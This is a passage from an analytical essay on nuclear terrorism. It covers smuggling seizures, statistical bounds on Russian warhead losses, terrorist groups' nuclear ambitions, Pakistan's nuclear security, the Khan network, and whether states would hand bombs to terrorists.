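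There were no confirmed seizures between mid-1995 and 1998. Optimists credited better security, while pessimists suspected that clumsy thieves had been replaced by skilled ones who avoided being caught. The cases since 1998 give the pessimists some support, because they involved smuggling routes south towards possible users in the Middle East and showed some signs of organised groups. But in December 2001, police near Moscow caught a gang selling over a kilogram of "weapons-grade" uranium that was actually ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 2.4 percent.

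By the end of 2001 the IAEA had confirmed 181 trafficking incidents, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*. Seventeen involved HEU or plutonium, and more than half of those dated from 1993 to 1995. The most recent breakdown by material, in Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, lists 290 incidents since 1993 that involved trafficking or malicious intent, 12 of them with enriched uranium and two with plutonium. The later count for these two materials is probably lower because the agency now separates incidents with evidence of criminal intent from the rest. The criminal-intent category had grown to 359 by the end of 2025, out of 4,626 incidents in the IAEA's database, as Nuclear Engineering International reports.

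Seizures of weapons-usable material have become rare but have not stopped. In March 2010 three Armenians took 18 grams of uranium enriched to 89.4 percent on a train from Yerevan to Tbilisi, according to NTI (2013), an American nuclear security organisation. In 2011 police in Moldova seized a sample of highly enriched uranium, which the Center for Public Integrity (2015) links to earlier seizures in Bulgaria in 1999 and Paris in 2001. Each time the sellers said the sample came from a larger cache. Nobody has proved this, but experts who studied the cases find it credible. The Center for Public Integrity also reports that the seven people prosecuted were only low-level members of the smuggling ring.

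The latest publicly known case dates from February 2022, when associates of Takeshi Ebisawa, a Japanese trafficker, showed samples of nuclear material to an undercover American agent in Thailand. Ebisawa thought the buyer was an Iranian general. The samples contained "detectable quantities" of weapons-grade plutonium, according to the DEA's *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Conspiring to Traffic* (2026), which does not specify a weight. An American court sentenced Ebisawa in March 2026.

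### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that Russia really lost none of its 25,000 weapons. If each weapon independently had a chance r of going missing over the whole period, the chance of losing none was (1 − r)^25,000. At Cheney's 1 percent, this is about 1 in 10^109, so his premises cannot all have been right.

The usual way to see how large r could still have been is to find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

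(1 − r)^25,000 = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/25,000, or 0.012 percent

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the numerator is close to 3 however large the stock is. With 95 percent confidence, the loss rate was no higher than 0.012 percent. At that rate, three of 25,000 weapons would be lost on average, compared with 250 at Cheney's rate.

This bound assumes that every loss would have become known, but outsiders know only that no missing weapon has turned up. If a lost weapon had only a one-in-two chance of coming to light, the bound would double to six weapons, and if the chance were one in ten, it would be 30. Cheney's 250 would fit the record only if the chance were as low as about one in 80. That seems unlikely, because owners can count warheads more easily than uranium in a factory's pipes, and a thief who wants money has to approach buyers, many of whom have been police.

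Still, we can't assume that every loss would have become public. Russian officials contradicted one another for years about thefts of material. The head of Russian foreign intelligence warned Yeltsin in 1992 that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russia's weapons to gain control of them, and foreigners still do not know the original number of tactical weapons. Discovery of missing material also often depended on luck. Police found the plutonium in Tengen while investigating something else. At Sukhumi, nobody could check the stock for five years. If Lebed's 100 weapons had disappeared, the loss rate would have been 0.4 percent, more than thirty times the bound.

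Shared causes weaken the bound further. Weapons in one depot have the same guards and commander, and unpaid wages or a coup can affect many depots at once. If weapons are lost or kept in groups, 25,000 weapons provide far fewer than 25,000 separate tests. The table divides them into equal groups, each either lost or kept as a whole.

| Independent groups | Weapons in each | 95% upper bound on the loss rate | Expected loss at that rate | Chance of a clean record at Cheney's 1% |
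|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1 | 0.012% | 3 | About 1 in 10^109 |
| 2,500 | 10 | 0.12% | 30 | About 1 in 80 billion |
| 250 | 100 | 1.2% | About 300 | 8% |
| 15 (one per republic) | About 1,670 | 18% | About 4,500 | 86% |

The thefts of material suggest that losses cluster. Russia had scores of sites with weapons or weapons-usable material, yet the material in eight of the first ten cases on Potter and Sokova's list certainly or probably came from only four places, and in four of those eight from one research institute at Obninsk. Even an accurate loss rate for the whole country would have been misleading, because most sites had no known thefts and a few had several.

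The shared cause that mattered most for warheads was probably the Russian state. One military organisation looked after them, so the discipline that protected one depot generally protected the others, and a breakdown could have exposed many at once. Allison made this point in *Why Russia's Meltdown Matters*, published in The Washington Post during a later economic crisis, when he warned that authority was disintegrating in a country with thousands of warheads. Authority held, and the warheads stayed where they were. If their safety depended mainly on that authority, the 1990s were closer to one test of it than to 25,000 separate tests, and it was likely that no warheads would be lost even if Cheney's 1 percent was right.

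## Since the 1990s: groups that sought nuclear weapons

Most of the Russian thieves of the 1990s had no buyer. Nuclear terrorism requires a group that wants a bomb and can get the material, and for years American intelligence agencies thought no group wanted one. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) quotes a National Intelligence Estimate of April 1986, in which analysts concluded that a few terrorist groups might be capable of setting off a nuclear device and that the constraints on them were therefore probably "behavioral". Like Jenkins, the analysts thought mass killing would drive away a group's sympathisers.

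Since the 1990s, only al Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have clearly made a sustained effort to get a nuclear weapon. *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn et al., 2011) adds armed groups from Russia's North Caucasus, including Chechnya, though the evidence for them is thinner. The Islamic State had the means to try, but nobody has published evidence of a serious programme. Several other groups have talked about nuclear weapons or threatened nuclear sites, which is much easier than trying to acquire a weapon.

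### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a rich apocalyptic sect with trained scientists among its members and a large following in Russia. In March 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. Investigations after the attack revealed that it had also pursued nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. US Senate investigators reported later in 1995 that the cult had bought a sheep station in Western Australia and looked for uranium there. They also described notes by a senior member who often visited Russia, which included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead.

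Neither route got far. Aum had no enrichment plant for any uranium it might have mined, and its written question about price is not evidence that anyone offered to sell. According to the joint assessment, the cult appears to have given up its interest in nuclear weapons. Aum put much more effort into chemical and biological weapons, which it could hope to make on its own, and the arrests after the subway attack ended those programmes too.

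In the RAND study *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, Daly, Parachini and Rosenau (2005) compared Aum with al Qaeda and with a loss of reactor fuel in the Congo. They concluded that large resources, and even a safe haven in a friendly state, do not guarantee a group's success. They also found that Russian officials seemed less corrupt, and Russian material and expertise more secure, than many Western analysts had alleged. As far as anybody knows, Aum failed to buy any weapons-usable material, despite its wealth, its good Russian contacts and the thefts of the 1990s.

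### Al Qaeda

Al Qaeda tried for longer. The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that the group had tried to acquire or make nuclear weapons for at least ten years (reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2004). Jamal al-Fadl, a defector from al Qaeda, testified in a New York court in 2001 about the earliest known attempt. He said he had helped the group look into buying uranium in Sudan in about 1993, but did not know whether it had completed the purchase. A CIA paper of January 1997, released with heavy deletions, also mentions an effort by Osama bin Laden's agents to buy uranium, which it dates to 1994.

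In a Time magazine interview published in January 1999, bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. In August 2001, he and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, in Afghanistan. Bunn and colleagues describe the two as leading nuclear weapons scientists and write that the four men discussed nuclear weapons at length. But Mahmood had spent his career on uranium enrichment and reactors, and that expertise is different from knowing how to build a bomb without a state's nuclear industry.

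The fullest official account is a chapter on al Qaeda in Afghanistan by the Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction (2005), which reviewed American intelligence after its misjudgment of Iraq's weapons programs. Its account of the Pakistani contacts is more restrained. According to the chapter, the scientists discussed devices that would need "hard-to-obtain materials like uranium", so al Qaeda seems to have faced the same obstacle that had stopped Aum.

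Much of the rest comes from former CIA officials. George Tenet was the agency's director, and Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the team it set up after September 2001 to investigate al Qaeda's work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They say Abdel Aziz al-Masri ran a dedicated nuclear programme and answered directly to al-Zawahiri. Bunn and colleagues cite both men's accounts and the joint assessment for this, but the three sources are not fully independent, because Mowatt-Larssen also co-wrote the joint assessment.

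The same former officials are the main source for al Qaeda's last known attempt. From late 2002, its cell in Saudi Arabia negotiated to buy what it believed were three Russian nuclear bombs. Al Qaeda leaders under loose house arrest in Iran told the cell to go ahead if a Pakistani expert, using his own equipment, confirmed that they were genuine. A radical cleric close to the cell's leader wrote a religious ruling permitting the use of nuclear weapons against American civilians. The Saudi authorities then arrested the cleric and the leader. As far as Bunn and colleagues know, American intelligence never identified the expert. The objects were probably fakes, since no Soviet weapon has ever turned up outside Russian control, and Daly and colleagues found that even sophisticated groups had fallen for nuclear scams.

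The table sorts the main claims about al Qaeda by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It tried to buy uranium in Sudan, about 1993 to 1994 | Court testimony and a declassified CIA paper |
| It discussed nuclear devices with Pakistani scientists, 2001 | Official inquiry and former CIA officials |
| It collected documents on nuclear weapons | Official inquiry, and papers that CNN journalists found in a Kabul house |
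| It tested conventional explosives for a nuclear programme | Former CIA officials |
| It tried to buy three supposed Russian bombs, 2002 to 2003 | Former CIA officials |
| It already had nuclear weapons, November 2001 | Bin Laden's own claim to a Pakistani journalist |

The evidence contradicts only the last of these claims. In May 2002, experts from the CIA and the Department of Energy judged that there was still no credible information that al Qaeda had obtained a weapon or the material for one. Searches in Afghanistan had found no radioactive material suitable for weapons. One manual that American forces recovered discussed publicly available ideas about the nuclear fuel cycle and some weapons-related issues.

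CNN asked three experts to review its documents, and reported in January 2002 that al Qaeda was pursuing a serious programme with a heavy emphasis on a nuclear device. David Albright, a physicist and one of the three, wrote in *Al Qaeda's Nuclear Program* that the group had developed only limited technical capabilities in Afghanistan, but would probably have acquired nuclear weapons eventually if it had stayed there. The second judgement is hard to assess. A secure base gives a group time to recruit and experiment, but al Qaeda had one for about five years and apparently left without any usable material.

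A count of groups that tried to get nuclear weapons is a minimum, because American agencies might also have missed some. The 2005 commission found that analysts had no hard data for their most serious judgement, that bin Laden had no nuclear device. That judgement turned out to be right, but the same analysts had badly underestimated al Qaeda's biological programme. An official told the commission that they might still not appreciate the programme's size if nobody had found "a couple key pieces of paper".

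Al Qaeda seems to have failed because it could not get nuclear material, lost its Afghan base in 2001, and then lost many of the people involved to arrests and killings. Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), considers such disruption a likely reason why no attack followed. He adds that the leaders may have refused to settle for an attack smaller than those of 2001, and notes that al-Zawahiri cancelled a planned cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better". He also concedes that some of the group's nuclear talk may have been bluster or deception. The joint assessment found no sign in 2011 that al Qaeda had abandoned its nuclear ambitions, but concluded that it had probably become less able to manage a large project.

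### The North Caucasus groups

Nearly all the evidence about the North Caucasus groups comes from Russian officials. In October 2001 General Igor Valynkin, who commanded the force that guards Russia's nuclear weapons, confirmed that terrorist teams had twice scouted weapon storage sites, whose locations are secret. The state newspaper later reported two more cases, involving the trains that carry the weapons. The joint assessment also mentions a past plan to seize a submarine carrying nuclear weapons, and NTI notes that these groups planted radiological material in Moscow.

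Russia was at war in Chechnya and wanted other governments to see its opponents as international terrorists, so its officials had a reason to exaggerate. But Valynkin had no obvious interest in revealing that strangers had found his depots. His statement is probably the strongest evidence on the list, though watching a site is much easier than breaking into it. The submarine plan was more ambitious, but there is no public evidence that anybody tried to carry it out. Planting radiological material is weak evidence that a group could get a bomb. Bunn and colleagues call the evidence of Chechen interest "suggestive", which seems about right. The joint assessment credits Russian counter-terrorism with weakening these groups' ability to run large projects, though they continued to carry out deadly attacks in Moscow and elsewhere.

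### The Islamic State

The Islamic State seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, including the cities of Mosul and Raqqa. Bunn and colleagues judged that it had more money, territory and people than al Qaeda ever had, and was better able to recruit experts from abroad. Its apocalyptic ideology foresaw a final war with the West. In 2016, however, Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence of a significant nuclear weapons effort by the group.

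Bunn and colleagues regarded a discovery in Belgium as the most worrying sign. In November 2015, police investigating that month's Paris attacks found that some of the people involved had secretly filmed the home of a senior official for hours. He worked at a Belgian nuclear research centre that held a substantial amount of highly enriched uranium (HEU). The plotters may have meant to kidnap him or his family to gain access to the material, but Bunn and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The Center for Public Integrity presented the filming as part of a plot to build a dirty bomb. Bunn and colleagues disagree, because investigators had found no clear evidence of whether the plotters wanted radioactive material, HEU, sabotage or something else.

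Other signs are weaker still. In May 2015 the group's English-language magazine ran an article, under the name of the British hostage John Cantlie, about an imagined purchase of a nuclear weapon from corrupt officials in Pakistan. It gave no evidence that such a plan existed. The New York Times reported that the group had spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a mythical substance that swindlers have long sold as an ingredient of nuclear weapons. If so, at least some members were interested, but they evidently had no expert to correct them. A Belgian named Ilyass Boughalab left a job in the sensitive areas of a nuclear power plant to fight in Syria. His case shows that a violent movement can attract somebody with access to a nuclear site, but a power plant does not normally hold material for a bomb.

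The Islamic State held Mosul for about three years and lost its last territory in Syria in 2019. There is still no public evidence that it used its time in Mosul for a nuclear weapons programme. The most capable group of its kind may therefore never have seriously tried to acquire nuclear weapons, so a group's wealth and cruelty alone are not enough to infer that it has tried.

### Violent accelerationists

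More recently, concern has extended to "accelerationists", extremists who want to hasten the collapse of society through violence. Roecker names two such groups in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, an NTI paper of August 2025. He writes that one of them, the Atomwaffen Division, an American group that has since disbanded, expressed interest in nuclear weapons and that its members planned to destroy the Turkey Point nuclear power plant near Miami. He cites no court record for the plot, and his paper wrongly dates the October 2023 Hamas attack to 2024, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, the members were planning sabotage rather than trying to acquire a nuclear weapon.

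The second group is the Order of Nine Angles, which admires both Hitler and bin Laden and urges its followers to join the military for training. In 2020 Ethan Melzer, an American soldier and member of the group, planned an attack on his own unit, which was about to move to a base in Turkey. He sent classified details about the base and its guards to a Telegram channel. A court sentenced him to 45 years in prison in March 2023. The connection with nuclear weapons depends on a report by the website Task & Purpose, which identified the base as Incirlik, where the United States keeps some of its nuclear bombs.

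According to Roecker, Melzer aimed to kill large numbers of soldiers, but Roecker does not claim that Melzer wanted to take a weapon. The case matters more as a warning about insiders. Roecker says Melzer joined the army to serve the group's aims, unlike the Russian thieves, most of whom needed money. An employer that watches for debt or sudden changes in behaviour could easily miss someone who had violent intentions from the start. But neither group adds to the number of known attempts to acquire a nuclear weapon or weapons-usable material.

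### Would the material be enough?

Nobody has seen a group try to turn material into a weapon, so experts have to judge that step from physics, the experience of states and what groups have managed in other fields. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, Wier and Bunn (2006) accept that a nuclear attack might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but conclude that if a highly capable group had a stolen bomb or enough material to make one, there would be "few grounds for confidence" that it would fail to use it.

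American intelligence reached a similar view of al Qaeda in 2001, although writers have sometimes overstated it. Bunn and colleagues report that the agencies considered a crude nuclear bomb "well within" the group's capabilities if it had the material. The 2005 commission used that phrase for a dirty bomb, and wrote only that a crude nuclear device was "within" al Qaeda's capabilities if it could obtain the material. The commission also criticized a November 2001 CIA paper for making important judgements about the group's technical expertise without explaining their basis. The official view therefore supports Wier and Bunn, but it adds less independent evidence than its frequent quotation suggests.

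Michael Levi, a physicist who wrote *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), thinks this way of putting the question makes terrorists look too capable. The Wilson Center's *Book Launch* summarises his argument. He argues that a nuclear plot has to succeed at every stage, from getting the material to setting off the weapon, while the defenders need to stop it only once. This reverses what the IRA told the British government after trying to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, that it had to be lucky only once while its enemies had to be lucky always. Levi agrees that "design is not the hard part", but compares a group that has found instructions with somebody who owns a car manual and wants to build a car in a garage. He also objects to the assumption that a group clever enough to steal material must be good at the science and engineering that follow.

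The number of stages in a plot strongly affects its chance of success. A hypothetical plot with five stages and an 80 percent chance of passing each has a 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, chance of passing all five. If defenders lower the chance at each stage to 70 percent, the overall chance falls by about half, to 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, even though no single defence is very good. John Mueller, a sceptical political scientist, has used a much longer chain of this kind to reach a minute probability.

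Each probability in the multiplication must be the chance of passing that stage given that the plot has passed the earlier ones. A group that has stolen HEU has probably shown unusual discipline and found skilled helpers, so its later chances may be better than those of an average group, although Levi is right that success at theft does not prove skill at engineering. A group may also be able to try again after a failure. Five independent attempts with a 17 percent chance each would give about a 60 percent chance of at least one success. Al Qaeda survived several failed attempts, but police action after the subway attack prevented Aum from resuming its programmes.

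Wier and Bunn disagree with Levi less than it first appears, because they estimate different things. Wier and Bunn consider what a highly capable group could do once it has the material, while Levi considers the whole plot, including theft, transport and the risk of discovery. Somebody could think that such a group with the material has a one in two chance of success, and still think that a new plot has less than one chance in a hundred. On either view, protecting the material is the first priority. Levi's view also gives governments a reason to spend money on intelligence, policing and borders, since even imperfect defences later in the plot reduce its chance of success.

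*Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Potter's review of Levi's book, places Levi in the middle of a wide range of opinion. Most experts accept that a non-state group could make a crude weapon from HEU without a state's help, but they disagree about how large and skilled the group would have to be. Some think very little skill would be enough, while some senior Russian nuclear officials have denied that such a group could do it at all, even with sufficient material. Potter criticises Levi for largely ignoring the thousands of tactical weapons in Russian and American arsenals, which Potter considers the most likely choice for a group that wanted a finished bomb.

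Levi also draws on evidence about how groups choose their plans. According to Potter, several analysts have found that many terrorist organisations, including al Qaeda, are cautious about their methods. Their members may be willing to die, but not for an operation likely to fail. American drug-enforcement estimates gave cocaine leaving South America a 35 to 70 percent chance of reaching the United States. A drug smuggler can absorb such losses by sending many shipments, but a group with material for a single bomb would risk all of it on one shipment. Better border security might therefore persuade the group not to start.

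Mowatt-Larssen instead argues that al Qaeda chose its weapons for their effect on a particular target, however hard they were to get, and that by the usual standards of risk the September 2001 plot would also have looked too complicated to attempt. But that plot used hijacking, which terrorists had practised for decades, and needed no scarce material. It is good evidence that al Qaeda could run a long and complicated operation, but much weaker evidence that it would have committed everything to a technology it had never made work.

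### Help from AI

AI models could affect this step by giving a group technical knowledge that it would otherwise have to learn or recruit experts to provide. Roecker thinks AI could help a group acquire the knowledge needed for a crude nuclear device faster, but he gives this one sentence and offers no test results. He spends more time on threats to nuclear facilities, such as automated drone attacks, attacks on digital systems and propaganda aimed at operators. His paper presents a private organisation's view and is not evidence that any government has changed its assessment of the barrier. The official assessments of 1977, 1986, 2001 and 2005 were all made long before today's AI models.

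Those assessments also assumed that much of the necessary knowledge was already available. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1977 judgement was about a group without access to secret literature, so easier access to published information should not change it much. Levi's argument leaves more room for an effect, because he thinks the difficulty lies in practical work and in the many ways a project can go wrong. An AI model that could help a group find its mistakes, or replace an expert it had failed to recruit, would reduce that difficulty. The group would still need HEU or separated plutonium, which no AI model can supply.

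## 1998 to 2013: new nuclear states and their control of weapons

A non-state group depends on a state for a nuclear weapon or the material to make one, so every new nuclear-armed state is another possible source. The danger it adds depends on how well it controls its weapons and material. Waltz (1981) takes the most optimistic view of this danger in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He counted seven nuclear states, including India and Israel, and thought there might someday be ten, twelve or eighteen. He correctly expected the number to grow slowly.

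Waltz was mainly interested in war. He argued that states must provide for their own security because no higher authority protects them from one another. In his view, nuclear weapons make this easier, because a country that can punish an attacker has less need to conquer territory. They also make leaders careful. Waltz contrasted the caution of the Cuban missile crisis with the way Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War, which they expected to win easily. He thought the same fear of disaster would make new nuclear states look after their weapons. He also found it odd that people who thought a terrorist gang could hide a bomb doubted that a government could.

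This reasoning is weaker for theft than for war. A leader who starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation against his own country, but if he neglects a storage site, a stolen bomb may explode somewhere else, and he will suffer for it only if the victim traces the bomb and holds him responsible. A government may also fail to keep control of its weapons even if it badly wants to.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies organisations, took up this last point in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter that grew out of a 1994 article. His pessimism about proliferation does not depend on irrational leaders. He starts from the premise, as summarised on Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* page, that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons, not "states" or "statesmen". Large organisations rely on routines, often accept the first solution that seems adequate, and contain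 units that compete with one another. They can also fixate on a narrow target until they lose sight of its purpose. For example, a guard force might pass every item on its inspection list and still leave a gap that no item covers.

Sagan expected these problems to be worse in many new nuclear states, where soldiers govern or strongly influence weak civilian leaders. Officers who are busy with domestic politics have less time for their profession, and a leader who fears a coup promotes officers for loyalty over competence. Sagan tested his theory on the United States, reasoning that if its professional, civilian-controlled military had such problems, other militaries would have more. That does not quite follow, because the Cold War superpowers kept huge arsenals ready to fire, and a small arsenal in storage offers fewer chances for error.

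Sagan wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the new nuclear states, which had few weapons, stored the components apart from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. He also suggested that the United States share its knowledge of storage security and staff screening, but warned that such help could backfire if it convinced a new nuclear state that keeping a large arsenal on high alert was safe.

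### Pakistan

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons on 28 and 30 May 1998, about two weeks after India. In October 1999 its army overthrew the elected government. Pakistan therefore had the weak civilian control that worried Sagan. It also had a hostile neighbour and violent Islamist groups, some of which its security services had supported. Litwak calls it "the most dangerous country" and describes attempts by radical Islamists to infiltrate its nuclear establishment.

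Pakistan also fears that India, or even the United States, might destroy or seize its arsenal. It keeps the locations secret, and the press reported in November 2001 that its military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, had ordered weapons moved to new sites after the 11 September attacks. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages the arsenal, which can only have strengthened the case for dispersing the weapons. Dispersal protects them from an enemy state, but it also means more sites, more journeys and more people with access. Outside experts generally believe that in peacetime Pakistan stores most warheads separately from its missiles and aircraft. If so, a complete weapon would be harder to steal, but this protection would shrink in a crisis, when soldiers prepared the weapons for use.

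Tactical weapons make this trade-off harder. In April 2011 Pakistan first tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, intended to stop an Indian armoured advance. With that range it is useful only near the front, so the army would have to move it out of storage early in a conflict. Pakistani officials insist that the central leadership would keep control. According to Litwak, the Obama administration reportedly offered to relax controls on nuclear exports to Pakistan if Pakistan capped its programme, especially these weapons. No deal followed, and independent estimates in the mid-2020s put the arsenal at about 170 warheads.

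Militants have repeatedly broken into Pakistani military sites. In October 2009 gunmen in army uniforms entered the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi and took hostages. In May 2011 a handful of fighters got into the Mehran naval air base in Karachi, destroyed two surveillance aircraft and held out for most of a day. Others entered the Kamra air base in August 2012, and in September 2014 naval personnel took part in an attempt to seize a frigate in Karachi. No public evidence shows that any of the attackers wanted a nuclear weapon, and Pakistan has never confirmed that it kept one at any of the bases. The attacks show that militants could get past the guards of important installations and recruit servicemen, but they are poor evidence about the separate force that guards nuclear weapons.

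Litwak reports that in 2009 the CIA intercepted a conversation in which two Taliban leaders in Pakistan seemed to say that their group had acquired "nuclear devices". According to one official, this frightened the American government's entire policy staff, but the alarm turned out to be unfounded.

Pakistan has substantially changed how it controls its nuclear weapons since the tests. In 2000 it set up a National Command Authority to decide nuclear policy, with a military secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, to run the arsenal. The division took charge of laboratories that had been rivals and largely independent. It built up a security force of many thousands, introduced screening of nuclear staff, and says that its warheads have coded locks. The United States paid for training and equipment, reportedly worth about $100 million by 2007, but Pakistan did not let Americans visit the weapon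 sites to see how it used the aid.

Recent American judgements differ more in tone than in substance. In October 2022 President Biden said Pakistan was perhaps one of the most dangerous nations in the world, with nuclear weapons "without any cohesion", but within days the State Department expressed confidence in Pakistan's ability to secure them. In its 2025 threat assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Pakistan was maintaining the security of its nuclear material and its command and control. Outsiders cannot check whether the weapons and material are secure, and American officials have a diplomatic reason to avoid criticising Pakistan publicly.

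Since 1998, Pakistan has had a coup, an insurgency, wars with India and several attacks on its bases, and no weapon is known to have gone missing. This is some evidence that a new nuclear state can keep control of its weapons. However, a single army guards all of Pakistan's weapons, as was the case with the Soviet weapons in the 1990s, so the record mostly reflects that army having held together.

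### The Khan network

Pakistan's worst known failure of control involved nuclear technology, and the man responsible, Abdul Qadeer Khan, was a national hero. Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for gas centrifuges, which spin fast to separate uranium isotopes, and knowledge of the firms that made their parts. He then ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory at Kahuta and built a network of foreign suppliers for it. From the late 1980s, the network also sold nuclear technology to other countries.

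| Customer | When | What the network supplied or offered |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | From 1987 | Centrifuge drawings and parts, and later drawings of a more advanced model |
| Iraq | 1990 | An offer of help with enrichment and a weapon design, which led to no known sale |
| North Korea | 1990s onwards | Nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Musharraf |
| Libya | From 1997 | Complete centrifuges, parts for many more, uranium in the form that centrifuges use, and a weapon design |

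The network's largest deal was with Libya, which ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges. A factory in Malaysia made components, a businessman in Dubai handled much of the trade, and engineers and middlemen in Europe, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. In October 2003 the German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted the ship *BBC China* to an Italian port and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December and handed over what it had bought. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without the government's authorisation. Musharraf pardoned him at once, but Khan remained under house arrest until 2009. Khan later claimed he had been a scapegoat. Many analysts doubt that he could have exported centrifuges from a guarded laboratory without some senior officers knowing.

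All of the network's known customers were governments, the only buyers with the industry to use centrifuges. Libya had oil money and a whole country to work in, but it had not produced any enriched uranium for a weapon by the time it gave up its weapons program. Centrifuges would be nearly worthless to a group in hiding. A weapon design is easier to hide and copy, though it is useless without fissile material. Investigators later found electronic copies of designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of the network, and nobody can be sure they found every copy.

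The A. Q. Khan network increased the danger mainly by helping more states move towards nuclear weapons. That effect is hard to measure, because North Korea already had a plutonium programme and Libya abandoned its effort. The network's help with Iran's centrifuges had the most lasting consequences.

Khan's network also exposed a gap in the law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts governments, and several countries had weak laws, or none, against private firms making centrifuge parts for export. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member. It forbids states to help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to make such acquisition a crime. States must also account for and physically protect related materials, and control their borders and exports. The resolution defines a non-state actor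 as any person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of a state, which includes smuggling rings as well as terrorist groups.

Resolution 1540 requires "appropriate effective" measures without defining them. A Security Council committee collects national reports and matches countries that need help with countries that offer it, but it does not inspect storage sites or punish poor security. Brune and Proctor (2012), in *Assessing the Global Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, left participation in such arrangements out of their index of the threat because terrorists do not respect treaties and states often fail to comply with them. The first reason is weaker than the second, because the resolution is meant to change the behaviour of the governments, exporters and guards who stand between terrorists and the material, and it can do so even if terrorists ignore it.

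### Would a government hand over a weapon?

Khan sold technology for money. A more frightening possibility is that a government might give a terrorist group a finished bomb to destroy an enemy's city, and escape punishment by staying anonymous. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) tested the assumption that the government could stay anonymous. Because there had been no nuclear terrorist attacks to study, they looked at how often investigators identify the group behind a conventional attack.

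Their data came from the Global Terrorism Database, and Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* puts the sample at more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008. According to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, the attacker was identifiable in only 40 to 45 percent of all cases, depending on the coding. The rate rises with the number of deaths. *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), a commentary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives 40 percent for attacks that killed at most four people and 73 percent for those that killed more than 100. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, the rate was 97 percent (36 of 37).

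After a victim identifies the group behind an attack, it must also identify the group's sponsor. Lieber and Press rely on reasoning rather than a success rate for this step. They argue that a government would trust only a competent group that it had worked with for years, and that most such groups have only one or two sponsors. Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, adds that Pakistan is the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. They conclude that a government that gave a group a nuclear weapon could not expect to remain anonymous, and that fear of such a transfer would not justify a war to stop Iran from getting the bomb.

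A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. Let a be the chance that the victim traces the bomb to the government that supplied it, G the value of the attack to that government if it escapes, and L its net loss if it does not. On average, the attack pays only if

(1 − a)G > aL, or G/L > a/(1 − a)

If a is 73 percent, the gain would have to be 2.7 times the loss. If a is 36 out of 37, the gain would have to be 36 times the loss, and few governments could value anything that much more than their own survival.

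The 97 percent figure is uncertain because it is based on only 37 attacks. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 percent to nearly 100. At 86 percent, the required ratio falls from 36 to about 6. If the rate is 97 percent but investigators who had found the group could identify its sponsor only four times in five, the overall chance of identifying the sponsor would be 78 percent and the ratio 3.5. These are still bad odds for a government that values its survival, so the argument holds at these lower rates.

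The quality of the attributions is a bigger problem. Groups often claim responsibility for their attacks, but a group working for a secret sponsor would try to keep quiet. A president about to go to war would also want better evidence than the compilers of a database need. In a comment on *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), a post about the article, Press replied that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of September 2001 to al Qaeda well before the group claimed them. He expected intercepted communications, informants and diplomatic pressure to matter more than laboratory analysis of the bomb's material. His answer is plausible because large attacks get enormous investigations. But investigators took almost three years to charge two Libyan agents with the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, which killed 270 people, and the main response to Libya was sanctions.

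Lieber and Press's argument depends on a government that is in control and has something to lose. Three cases put this to the test.

If a regime collapses, guards may sell or abandon weapons without orders from above, so the threat of retaliation has no leader to deter. Press accepted that chaos in Iran might one day leave a rogue commander with a bomb, and said that the article had not assessed this danger.

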